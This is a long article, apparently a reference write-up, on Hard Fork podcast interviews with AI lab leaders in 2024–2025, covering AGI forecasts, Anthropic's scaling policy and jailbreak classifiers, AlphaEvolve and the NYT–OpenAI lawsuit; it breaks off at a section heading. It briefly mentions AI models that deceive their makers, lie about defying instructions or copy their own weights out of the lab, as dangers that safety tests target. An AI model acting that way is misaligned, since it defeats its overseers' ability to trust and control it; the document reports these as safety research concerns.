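# Hard Fork's interviews with AI lab leaders and safety figures, 2024–2025

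## The podcast, its hosts and the February 2024 interview with Demis Hassabis

Hard Fork is a weekly technology podcast from The New York Times. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the paper, and Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, hosted it from October 2022 to September 2026. For most of that time they talked mainly about artificial intelligence, and they regularly interviewed the heads of the leading AI companies. In his June 2026 farewell post, *Leaving The Times*, Roose counted two interviews with Sam Altman of OpenAI, two with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and three with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In September 2025 they also interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the work of these companies will kill everyone. Roose and Newton asked all of these people many of the same questions, for listeners who mostly do not work in AI, so the answers can be compared.

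Several terms recur in the interviews. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can, though each guest sets the threshold differently. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers, or humanity, intend. P(doom), which began partly as a joke, is a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad.

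### From crypto to AI

When Roose and Newton pitched a podcast in 2021, Silicon Valley was in the middle of a cryptocurrency boom, and they expected to cover that, not AI. They first proposed a roundtable with three hosts called "Not Gonna Make It", a taunt that crypto investors aimed at people who stayed out. The Times turned it down. Then Kara Swisher left her own Times podcast, which left its feed available for a technology show, and Roose and Newton got the job. Their first-choice name was taken, so they used their second, Hard Fork, a crypto term for a change to a blockchain's rules that older software cannot accept, so that the chain can split in two.

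Crypto was in decline by the time they launched. Newton (2026) recalls in *What was Hard Fork?* that one of the first episodes covered the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, and admits he still fears that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, would have come on and "beguiled us" if they had started a little earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks into the run. In February 2023, Roose published a long and disturbing conversation with an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Newton credits the conversation with bringing AI safety into mainstream discussion, and remembers that it also drew a fair amount of ridicule.

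Episodes open with the hosts chatting, and the founding producer's rule was that listeners should hear somebody laugh before the theme music. The rest is some mix of news, a guest and a game. According to The New York Times' *Hard Fork* listing, in the episode of 7 August 2026 the hosts discussed a White House framework for regulating AI, interviewed Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, and finished with "Hot Mess Express", in which they rate the week's silliest technology headlines. Play Podcasts' *Hard Fork* page listed 200 episodes by June 2026, with a median length of an hour and seven minutes. A big guest could replace the usual segments, as Hassabis did in 2024.

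Solid audience figures are scarce. Roose wrote only that the show was soon doing "respectable numbers". The YouTube version of the Hassabis interview had 71,646 views by May 2024, but that excludes audio listeners, who were probably most of the audience. About 700 people came to the first live taping in San Francisco in June 2025.

Both founders have left the show. Roose announced in June 2026 that they were leaving to start their own company. He expected the last episode in August, but it came out on 18 September. Their new programme, *Machine Gods*, started in October in partnership with the American public broadcaster NPR. It comes out twice a week, and NPR (2026) plans to broadcast it on radio in early 2027. Earlier in 2026, Newton had also made a Platformer podcast mini-series on AI and jobs without Roose. The New York Times kept the *Hard Fork* name and, on 1 October, introduced the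 writer Max Read on the show's feed as guest host "for the next few months". New episodes were still appearing in November.

### Disclosures, opinions and the charge of closeness

The hosts read out two disclosures before talking about AI, so regularly that at the live taping one of them asked the crowd who was excited to hear them. In that evening's episode, Newton says that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. Roose says that he works for the New York Times Company, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over alleged copyright violations in the training of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The company filed the suit in December 2023, and Altman argued about it on stage in 2025. Newton's partner is now his fiancé, and Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, a 2026 interview with an Anthropic employee, includes the disclosure about him in writing.

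Each host has a tie that bears on one of the three companies. Neither tie is to Google, so the Hassabis interviews have the fewest apparent conflicts of interest, although Google is a large investor in Anthropic and competes with OpenAI.

Both men have also published their views on AI. In a December 2024 Platformer essay, "The phony comforts of AI skepticism", Newton divided critics of AI into those who think the technology is fake and bad and those who think it is real and dangerous. He sided with the second group because he thought people who expect AI to fizzle out would not prepare for it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom Newton had cited as an example of the first group, replied that Newton had misrepresented him. Roose went further in a March 2025 Times column, "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready." He expected one or more companies to claim AGI soon, probably in 2026 or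 2027, and thought that most institutions had no plan for it.

By the time Roose and Newton launched Machine Gods, they called their position "AI realism". *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026) reports that they place themselves between sceptics such as Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender, who doubt that language models can come close to superintelligence, and accelerationists who want the government to spread the technology as fast as possible. They think both camps have their own interests to protect. They take lab employees' warnings about catastrophe seriously, but say they have always resisted being "doomer journalists" because coverage that offers only panic leaves people feeling hopeless.

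Critics say the hosts are too close to the people they cover. Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer who regards the AI boom as a bubble, has repeatedly attacked both as boosters. Some of the best support for this charge comes from the hosts themselves. Newton writes that he and Roose are "steeped in Silicon Valley founder culture" and that it is contagious. Roose mentions that technology chief executives were among the show's fans. The remark about Bankman-Fried also amounts to an admission that a charming founder might have fooled them. And because the hosts want the same three executives back every year or so, they have an obvious reason not to make any of them too angry.

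Newton answers that they questioned the companies about safety from the beginning, and that the commentators who mocked them have kept finding ways to deny that anything important was happening. Roose ended his farewell post with advice from his first mentor at the Times, Floyd Norris, that a reporter earns respect from the people he covers by being accurate and fair, not by cheerleading. The two have also defended their habit of being unsure in public. Roose told the journalism podcast Longform that print feels definitive, whereas on a podcast "we can change our minds."

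The hosts' forecast has held up better than the views of the people who laughed at them in 2023. That does not answer the complaint about closeness, because a reporter can be right that AI is advancing quickly and still question a chief executive too gently about the company's response. Disclosures do not help much either. Listeners can learn from them where a bias might lie, but have to look at the interviews to see whether it changed a question.

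### Two interviews in 2023

Amodei first appeared on Hard Fork in July 2023, in an episode that also reviewed a Netflix dating show about deepfakes. *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety* introduced him as a man who had been anxious about AI "before it was cool", and whose anxiety led him to leave OpenAI and build a chatbot, Claude. Anthropic still faces the paradox in the title, since its founders make a technology they think may be very dangerous. The hosts interviewed Altman that November, two days before OpenAI's board fired him. He was back in the job within a week. At the 2025 live show, the hosts still called the timing surreal.

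### Demis Hassabis, February 2024

Hassabis was a chess prodigy, a video game designer and a neuroscientist before he co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014. DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. When Roose and Newton recorded their interview with him on 21 February 2024, he was running Google's main AI research.

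Hard Fork's *Demis Hassabis on Chatbots to AGI* (2024) comes with a list of timed chapters that shows how its 49 minutes were divided.

| Subject | Minutes and seconds |
|---|---|
| Gemini and Gemma | 7:54 |
| Open against closed models | 2:44 |
| How much personality chatbots should have | 1:30 |
| Gemini's pictures of people | 1:35 |
| Benefits of being at Google | 4:31 |
| The public's low opinion of AI | 2:14 |
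| AI for science and curing diseases | 3:13 |
| AGI | 4:40 |
| How to prepare for AGI | 4:27 |
| p(doom) | 4:32 |
| Whether AI will concentrate power | 7:23 |
| AI-proof jobs, and his own plans after AGI | 4:29 |

The conversation began with Google's products. Gemini is Google's main family of AI models, which customers reach through Google's own services. Gemma, released on the day of the recording, is a set of smaller models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone may download and run. Google therefore offered both closed and open models. Hassabis explained his view of open models that same week to another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel. He supported giving away systems like AlphaFold, which he thought people could not misuse. But he did not see how a company could publish the weights of the most capable general models and still keep them from bad actors, and he had not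 heard a clear answer from anyone else.

The interview then turned to Gemini's image generation. Users had found that Gemini, when asked for images of people in historical settings, would produce people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Hassabis told the hosts, in effect, that the tool should give users what they want and that this had been a silly failure. They moved on after a minute and a half. A day later Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people altogether, and the producers had to add a note to the episode. The timing was unfortunate, because the hosts had the head of the lab in front of them and could have asked him more about it. The failure was small and rather comic, but it was a real alignment failure, because a company had trained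 a model towards a reasonable goal and got behaviour that nobody at the company wanted.

About three minutes of the interview were about science. Hassabis has the most results to support his case for AI in this area, and his work on AlphaFold earned him a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry later that year. When Patel asked why he bothered with specialised scientific systems, he said that they bring benefits sooner than waiting for AGI would, that nobody knows how long AGI will take, and that real problems keep researchers honest.

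Hard Fork's description of the episode lists Hassabis's timelines for AGI as a subject of the interview. His public estimate hardly changed in this period. In May 2023 he told a Wall Street Journal conference that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", as Fortune (2023) reported, and he told Patel that he would not be surprised to see AGI-like systems within the next decade. His answer to Patel is less hedged than it sounds. In May 2026 he forecast AGI in four years or possibly less, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), which is within the window he gave in 2023.

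The hosts also asked Hassabis for his p(doom), and he would not give one. He was unhappy with the state of the whole debate. He pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun helped to invent modern neural networks and share a Turing Award for it, yet Hinton thinks AI may well destroy humanity and LeCun thinks this is nonsense. He argued that if those two disagree, nobody knows, and it makes no sense to put a number on the risk. He said he did know that the risk is not zero, and that even a fairly small risk would be worth careful research, which should start well before AGI is about to arrive. He hoped to have a better answer in five years.

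This was his settled view. In May 2023 he had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He has since explained that he would have liked a second sentence about the benefits, but signed because people like LeCun were telling the public that there was nothing to worry about. In that explanation he again described the risk as "nonzero" and the percentage as unknown.

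The argument is flawed, however, because disagreement between experts justifies a wide range of estimates but is a poor reason for giving none. Hassabis has thought about these questions for longer than almost anyone and is well able to judge Hinton's arguments against LeCun's. "Not zero" could mean one chance in ten thousand or one in three. Either might justify more safety research, which is all he concluded from it, but one in three would be very hard to reconcile with building AGI, which was the decision he was making. The five years are also a problem because they end in early 2029, and he forecast in 2026 that AGI could arrive by 2030.

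Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long and widely read commentaries on AI news, made part of this complaint at the time. He was disappointed that Hassabis claimed he could not choose between Hinton and LeCun, and doubted that Hassabis was being entirely candid, but allowed that refusing to name a number might be good public relations. His larger criticism was that Roose and Newton had mostly asked what he considered the wrong questions, and had got answers that Hassabis had presumably given many times before. He called the interview inessential and much preferred Patel's.

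If the complaint is about subject matter, it does not fit the chapter list very well. AGI, how to prepare for it, the chance of catastrophe and the concentration of power took up 21 of the 49 minutes. The question about power was the second-longest part of the conversation, and a viewer's comment suggests that the hosts used it to bring up OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit. A show for the general public can also reasonably ask which jobs will last.

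His point about how the hosts put their questions is better supported. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Demis Hassabis* covers much of the same territory, with chapters on timelines, alignment, governance and open models, but Patel's questions were harder to answer with stock replies. Roose and Newton asked for a probability, while Patel asked what Hassabis would have to see before he stopped training the next version of Gemini. Hassabis said that a system lying about defying its instructions might be a trigger, and that the laboratory would ideally pause until it understood why. When Patel asked how one aligns a system smarter than people, Hassabis listed methods, including tests for whether a model can deceive its makers or copy its own code outside the laboratory, and sealed environments for experimenting on it. Mowshowitz thought these answers were generic too and wanted firmer commitments, but they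 are specific enough that somebody could later hold Hassabis to them. Hassabis also told Patel that DeepMind was working on a written safety framework and would talk about it publicly that year, and DeepMind published one in May.

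## Dario Amodei in February 2025 and Demis Hassabis in May 2025

Amodei returned to Hard Fork on 28 February 2025, four days after Anthropic released its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. Investors were about to value the company at more than $60 billion, and DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had startled its American competitors in January with a cheap reasoning model, R1. The New York Times published the interview as *Anthropic’s C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* (2025) and listed its subjects as the new model, the AI arms race with China, and Amodei's hopes and fears for the next two years. This interview has the most obvious conflict of interest, because Newton's partner works at Anthropic.

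Claude 3.7 Sonnet could answer a question immediately or write out a long chain of reasoning first, a mode that Anthropic calls extended thinking. Longer reasoning usually helps with mathematics and code. People can also read the reasoning, and Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* includes studies of whether it is faithful, meaning whether it matches what actually led the model to its answer.

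### China, Paris and the coming shock

Amodei had been making the same case on China for weeks. At Davos in January, he skipped the evening parties to write an essay arguing that DeepSeek strengthened the case for controls on chip exports, according to a spring 2025 profile in Bloomberg Businessweek. That month he also wrote, in a passage Lockwood quotes, that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The case for export controls depends on the number of chips, because if such a system needs millions, a country that cannot buy them will struggle to build it, however good its researchers are.

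DeepSeek had built a strong model despite the existing controls, which some people took as proof that the controls did not work. Anthropic also gains commercially if Chinese competitors are short of chips. That February, ChinaTalk raised with Amodei the tension between wanting to restrict AI hardware and believing that AI will make people everywhere better off. His answer to all this depends on his timeline, because a few years' delay matters a great deal if the decisive systems are two years away and much less if they are twenty.

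He showed the same urgency at the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in Paris earlier in February. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to focus on security risks, economic disruption and keeping democracies ahead in AI. The company expected AI to amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

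Amodei was blunter on the podcast. Reece (2025), a software developer who thought him the most level-headed of the AI chief executives, quoted him as saying, "I think at that conference, some people are going to look like fools." Amodei warned public officials and company leaders that people would look back at their words in 2026 and 2027, and admitted that he was partly driven by not wanting to look like a fool himself. Now that this period has begun, anyone who treated AI in Paris as mainly a matter of investment and national champions looks worse than he does. But the country of geniuses has not arrived yet either, and there is a year left in the period he named.

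He also feared that the public would not see it coming. "I'm just worried that it'll be a shock to people when it happens," he told the hosts. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that people in his position have a duty to describe what is happening clearly and often. Sceptics quoted in the same profile wondered whether talk of danger was a way of making the product sound powerful. That may be a side effect, but Amodei has continued to warn of the dangers at some length. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he tried to map the risks and begin a "battle plan" against them.

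### How the Responsible Scaling Policy works

Amodei's most specific warning in the interview was about biological weapons. He thought there was a substantial chance that, within three to six months, Anthropic would have a model that could give real help to someone trying to make one. "Substantial" is vague, but he gave a time frame, and Anthropic had a procedure for deciding whether a model had become that capable.

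Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and loosely modelled it on the safety levels of American biology laboratories. As it stood in early 2025, it worked like this:

1. Anthropic defines a capability threshold. The relevant one covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying them. That means people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree.
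2. Staff and outside experts test the model. Nobody can safely test the real thing, so they use proxies, such as tasks about acquiring a virus, and have biosecurity specialists probe the model for dangerous help.
3. Anthropic decides whether the model is clearly below the threshold. If it is not, or if the company cannot tell, the stricter safeguards apply.
4. The safeguards cover deployment, meaning what users can get out of the model, and security, meaning whether someone can steal its weights. A thief with the weights could run the model without any of the deployment protections.
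5. If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic has to do something else in the meantime, such as weakening the model, blocking some answers or not releasing it.

The third step matters most. Tests for dangerous capabilities are slow, and their results are often ambiguous. A company that acted only on proof of danger could keep releasing models while its staff argued about the results, so the policy places the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe.

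Anthropic had released every earlier Claude model under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which involved training the model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers.

### The biological warning against events

The policy had just delayed a product when Amodei spoke to Roose and Newton. In mid-February, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff told him that the model might help people create bioweapons. The company's testing team was at a security conference in Santa Cruz, so they worked from a hotel room with outside biosecurity consultants while Amodei joined by video. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the team offered to go without sleep and finish in 72 hours. Amodei told them that they would do a bad job that way and should take longer. After almost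 a week they concluded that the model was below the threshold, and Anthropic released it slightly late, a delay Amodei called "painful".

The tests had still shown some improvement on the biological proxy tasks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company therefore decided to prepare the stricter safeguards for its next top model, whether or not it had proved by then that the model needed them.

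That model was Claude Opus 4, which came out just under three months after the podcast. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic announced it on 22 May with ASL-3 protections. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons proxies, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower ASL-2 standard.

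Amodei predicted the timing well, but what happened fell short of his warning. Anthropic had found that it could no longer rule out Opus 4 significantly helping a novice make a weapon, but it had not determined that the model could do this. It reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests were reassuring.

The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material as it appears. Anthropic wrote descriptions of forbidden, borderline and harmless uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. At first they covered only biological weapons. The company was worried about universal jailbreaks, prompting tricks that reliably get past the protections, because someone making a weapon would need long and repeated help. It was not trying to hide single facts that anyone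 can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It offered rewards to outsiders who found universal jailbreaks, and testers found a few that might have worked.

Anthropic listed more than a hundred security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because a model's weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the unusual traffic may reveal the theft.

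It is hard to say whether all this prevented anything, because there would be no attack to see if the safeguards worked or if the danger was exaggerated. Anthropic itself put AI-assisted biological attacks "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios". More than a year after giving the hosts a window of three to six months for the biological danger, Amodei wrote in a 2026 policy post that the dangers to cybersecurity had arrived and that biological risks "may soon follow", according to Free Press Journal's *Biological Risks May Soon Follow*.

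The policy was also voluntary, and the company could rewrite it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* made that complaint the day Opus 4 came out. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety's organisers later cited this in support of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". On 30 November, Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, so it shows that Anthropic will still slow down by choice, but not that it has promised to.

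### Demis Hassabis at Google I/O

Hard Fork published its next interview with Hassabis on 23 May, the day after the Opus 4 announcement. The hosts recorded it at Google's headquarters in California during I/O, its annual developer conference. The New York Times' *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis on Living in an A.I. Future* (2025) opens with the hosts disagreeing about what they had seen there. Roose thought Google was becoming "AGI-pilled". He said that a few years earlier its researchers had treated AGI as an eccentric interest of the DeepMind people in London, but now senior executives discussed it openly. Newton disagreed because Google's products mostly seemed to fit AI into "Google-shaped holes" such as search and email.

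Hassabis sided with Roose. He called DeepMind the "engine room" of Google and said that human-level AI was quite close, perhaps closer than people had thought a couple of years before. He also gave a reason to put little weight on Newton's evidence. He estimated that about 90 per cent of the work went into the same general models, whether the result was a shopping feature or a scientific tool, and said that what the company learned from each use could go back into the models. If that is right, an audience would see much the same thing from Google whether it was pursuing AGI or better email.

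The hosts were most curious about AlphaEvolve, a system DeepMind had announced that month. It searches for better computer programs by a process like natural selection. A fast Gemini model proposes many changes to a program, most of them useless, and a stronger model judges which look promising. An automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. One host had noticed that the researchers got more creative results by more or less encouraging the model to hallucinate, and Hassabis agreed that in this setting hallucination was close to imagination.

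Google had already used AlphaEvolve to design chips, schedule work in its data centres and improve matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that takes up most of an AI model's training. Hassabis called this use of AI to improve AI training "very nascent" self-improvement. People were still involved at each stage, the gains were measured in percentage points, and the method worked only where a computer could check the answer, as in mathematics and code.

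One host passed on a worry from someone who works in AI safety that Google, which had used AlphaEvolve internally for months before telling anyone, might also keep an AGI to itself for a while. Hassabis replied that the system posed no risk of that kind, that companies need both private testing and outside criticism, and that he did not know the details of how this release had gone. He added that AlphaEvolve was still separate from Gemini and that things would become more serious once the two were no longer separate. But the host had just pointed out that Google was using AlphaEvolve to speed up the code that trains its models. The separation was therefore less complete than Hassabis made it sound, although faster training code is a long way from an AI that designs its successor. He never said at what point Google would have to tell the public.

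### What Hassabis thought was missing

At the conference, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had predicted AGI before 2030, and Hassabis had said just after. Brin accused him of sandbagging, or deliberately setting expectations low. The hosts asked how two people with the same inside information could disagree. Hassabis said they barely disagreed. He said DeepMind had started in 2010 as a roughly twenty-year mission and was on track. He thought AGI would most likely arrive in five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035.

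Hassabis gave two reasons for not predicting AGI sooner. First, his definition requires a system that can do everything the human brain can do, even in theory. A machine that matched a typical person would be hugely important for the economy but would not count. Second, he saw two gaps in the models of the time. They were inconsistent, so an ordinary user could find silly mistakes in minutes, whereas even experts should struggle to find flaws in a true AGI. They also could not invent. He said that solving a famous conjecture would be "pretty good", but that coming up with one as deep as the Riemann hypothesis would be much harder. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which by his standard was an easier task than coming up with it.

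The hosts observed that people in the industry seemed to talk less about the risks as the models got better, and that the keynote had barely touched on them. Hassabis said that DeepMind was as committed to safety as ever. He expected things to get "very serious" in two or three years, when autonomous AI agents become really capable. Before then, he wanted international standards and agreed tests for safety and reliability, neither of which existed. He saw both sides of export controls, while Amodei had no doubts about them. Hassabis was uneasy about the ability to train frontier models spreading everywhere, but he also wanted the world to adopt Western technology. He hoped that AGI would take longer, so that countries had time to cooperate. The hosts didn't ask the obvious follow-up, which was what Google would do to make it take longer, and asked instead whether he felt he was in the home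 stretch.

### School, work and life in 2030

Hassabis gave students conventional advice. He said they should still study science and mathematics, learn to code, get very good with the latest AI tools, and above all learn how to learn. The assistant he wanted to build was a more interesting topic. It would read people's social media feeds for them and bring back only what they needed, so that other companies' algorithms could not wear down their attention. One of the hosts wondered how Google's advertising team would feel about that.

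The hosts pressed Hassabis harder on jobs. For the next five to ten years, he expected technology to destroy some jobs and create better ones, as it usually has, and he had not seen firm evidence that graduates were already losing out. One host then described a start-up where one person did data work that had taken 75 people at a previous company, and asked what the other 74 were supposed to do. Hassabis suggested that they might start their own companies, since the tools make that easier. Some of them will, but the answer is thin because founding a company is risky and most people have never wanted to do it. Amodei would soon give a far gloomier forecast for office workers.

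Hassabis imagined that around 2030 people would manage fleets of agents that might even earn money for them. After that he imagined "radical abundance", with AI helping to provide new materials, clean energy and cures for disease. He called how to share this wealth a political question, mentioned a universal high income, and admitted that the transition would be difficult. He thought work involving human contact would change last. The hosts reminded him that Amodei had told them he felt some melancholy watching AI overtake him at coding. Hassabis said it bothered him less, because he had been a serious chess player as a boy before computers beat the world champion, and people still play chess.

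Hassabis's timeline was essentially the same as in February 2024, and this time nobody asked for his p(doom). He said he had once thought it might be better to keep AI systems in the laboratory, but had come over the years to support releasing them early, because millions of users find problems that no testing team could. He was, if anything, in a weaker position on public opinion than in 2024, when he had told the hosts that the industry needed to show people clear benefits. The hosts now told him that hostility to AI had grown, and his main example of a benefit was an assistant that Google had not finished building.

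### Two timelines

| | Amodei | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| What he is predicting | AI at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields | AI that can do everything the human brain can do |
| Forecast in early or mid 2025 | 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | Just after 2030, mostly within five to ten years |
| How it arrives | AI that writes code and does AI research speeds up the next generation | Larger models, perhaps with one or more new breakthroughs |
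| Forecast in 2026 | A few years at most | Four years or possibly less |

The different definitions explain only part of the gap, since a system that matched Nobel laureates in most fields would come close to meeting Hassabis's. The larger disagreement is about how much AI can speed up its own development. Amodei thinks that once models are good enough at programming and research, each generation will help build the next one faster. Hassabis built a system somewhat like this, AlphaEvolve, but stressed that it worked only where a computer could check the answer. Amodei's dates are reasonable if most AI research can be checked that way, but progress could stall if the research depends on choosing the right question, which Hassabis says is where models are weakest.

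The two men discussed their forecasts at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The moderator reminded Amodei of his forecast for 2026 or 2027. Amodei said exact timing was always hard to predict, but he did not think his forecast would be far off, and he described the same loop of models helping to build models. Hassabis kept to his earlier estimate of even odds by the end of the decade. He thought coding and mathematics would be automated first because their answers are easy to check, and natural science would take longer because somebody has to run the experiments.

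Amodei worded his forecasts a little more loosely after that. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* he said the country of geniuses was just a few years away. Lockwood records him saying in 2026 that AI able to do most or all jobs would probably come in "much less than 5 years", and that it might then take one to five years to spread through white-collar work. That second delay makes his forecast harder to test, because it could still be right if mass automation hadn't happened by 2028. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives a stricter interpretation, in which AI should by then be able to do virtually all the remote work of any single company in most fields. No company had achieved this by early December 2026.

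Hassabis's forecast moved in the other direction. In May 2025 he put most of the probability between 2030 and 2035, and a year later he told Axios four years or possibly less, which means 2030 at the latest. The two forecasts were at least three years apart in early 2025 but now overlap.

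## Sam Altman and Brad Lightcap on stage in June 2025

On 24 June 2025, a month after the Hassabis interview at Google, Roose and Newton recorded their first show in front of an audience, at the SF Jazz Center in San Francisco. About 700 people attended, and the show sold out before the hosts announced a guest. The main guests were Altman, who had last been on the podcast two days before OpenAI's board fired him, and Brad Lightcap, the company's chief operating officer.

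### The early entrance

In Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, Newton recalls that Altman asked him backstage for "interesting questions only", and that he told Altman to feel free to troll him. Altman answered, "I don't strike first. But I do strike back."

The hosts then went out to fill five or six minutes on their own. They wanted to thank their families and run through OpenAI's recent news, which included a $6.5 billion deal for a hardware start-up run by the designer Jony Ive, a $200 million Pentagon contract and a partnership with the toy maker Mattel. They had read their usual disclosures at the start of the evening, but Roose also planned to say that he had no part in the Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and could not talk about it. Altman and Lightcap walked on and sat down before he got to that.

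Altman asked if the hosts would talk about "where you sue us because you don't like user privacy", and kept asking what they thought of the New York Times lawsuit. Roose asked if Altman was trying to get him fired, and said people should read the filings and make up their own minds. After Altman explained his complaint, Roose offered mock sympathy about how hard it must be when other people use your data against your wishes. PC Gamer used the joke in the headline of its article, *OpenAI execs whine about the New York Times lawsuit and user privacy*.

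Accounts differ on why Altman and Lightcap came out early. On stage, one of them said that staff had "just pushed us out", and Newton at first assumed a production mistake. By the time the hosts recorded the episode's introduction, they had concluded that nobody backstage had sent the two men out, and they called it a power move meant to fluster them. Altman emailed that night to apologise. Newton wrote in his column that Altman said he had taken "the joke" a bit too far, and the hosts added on Hard Fork that he had called himself "such an asshole". The apology makes the hosts' version more likely, although Altman may have been sorry only about his lawsuit remarks, and Newton had invited him to make trouble.

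Newton thought the episode showed how Altman had changed. After the firing, people often said that Altman told others what they wanted to hear and avoided confrontation, but now he was happy to confront two journalists in front of a full house. Newton concluded that Altman, who once had to satisfy a board with varied views on safety, now followed only his own rules. One prank is weak evidence for that conclusion, and Altman had done something similar before. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 he told the Times journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin on stage that he did not believe in being a rude guest, and then said that the newspaper was "on the wrong side of history".

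### The fight over the chat logs

The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI and Microsoft copied millions of articles to train their models, and that ChatGPT sometimes repeats those articles word for word. To prove the repetition, the Times needed to see what ChatGPT had told people. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence in the case, ordered the company to keep all chats from most consumer accounts, but not from those of large businesses and universities. Lightcap (2025), in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, called the order an overreach that broke OpenAI's promises to its users.

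The publishers suspected that some people used ChatGPT to get around paywalls, which would give them a reason to delete their chats. Judge Sidney Stein accepted this reasoning two days after the live show, when he refused to overturn Wang's order. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

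Altman had a fair complaint, since millions of people with no part in the case had asked OpenAI to delete something and it could not. But the company was also keeping tens of billions of chats for its own purposes. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much.

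OpenAI, which had wanted to resume deleting chats, reached an agreement with the publishers, reported in Mealey's *OpenAI, News Plaintiffs Reach Agreement Ending ChatGPT Output Preservation* (2025). Its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to store some data from that April to September.

By then the two sides were fighting over which chats the publishers could read. The publishers had first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted. In October OpenAI instead offered only the chats in that sample that a keyword search connected to the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample, and Stein upheld her order in January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats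 Become Evidence* (2026), Stein reasoned that users had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily, so their privacy interest was weaker than that of the people in the precedent OpenAI relied on, whose phones the government had secretly tapped. He also reasoned that chats containing no news articles could matter, because they might support OpenAI's defence.

PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI's expert searched the 20 million chats and found 24 verbatim copies. The publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words. OpenAI had spent months trying not to produce the data, but it then made these figures central to its case. Even at these rates, tens of billions of ChatGPT chats would contain tens of thousands of copies. The publishers also do not accept that they have seen everything.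 In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against copying. In July the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that the company had hidden and destroyed evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

The larger question is whether training on the articles was fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission. Both sides asked Stein in September 2026 to decide it without a trial. OpenAI argues that training turns articles into something new and that nobody can own facts. It relies on two California rulings in favour of Anthropic and Meta, both issued the week of the live show. The Times replies that the writers who sued in those cases never showed that a chatbot competed with their books, whereas ChatGPT answers questions that readers used to take to news sites. According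 to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), Stein will decide whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027. He had not ruled as of 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### "The takeoff has started"

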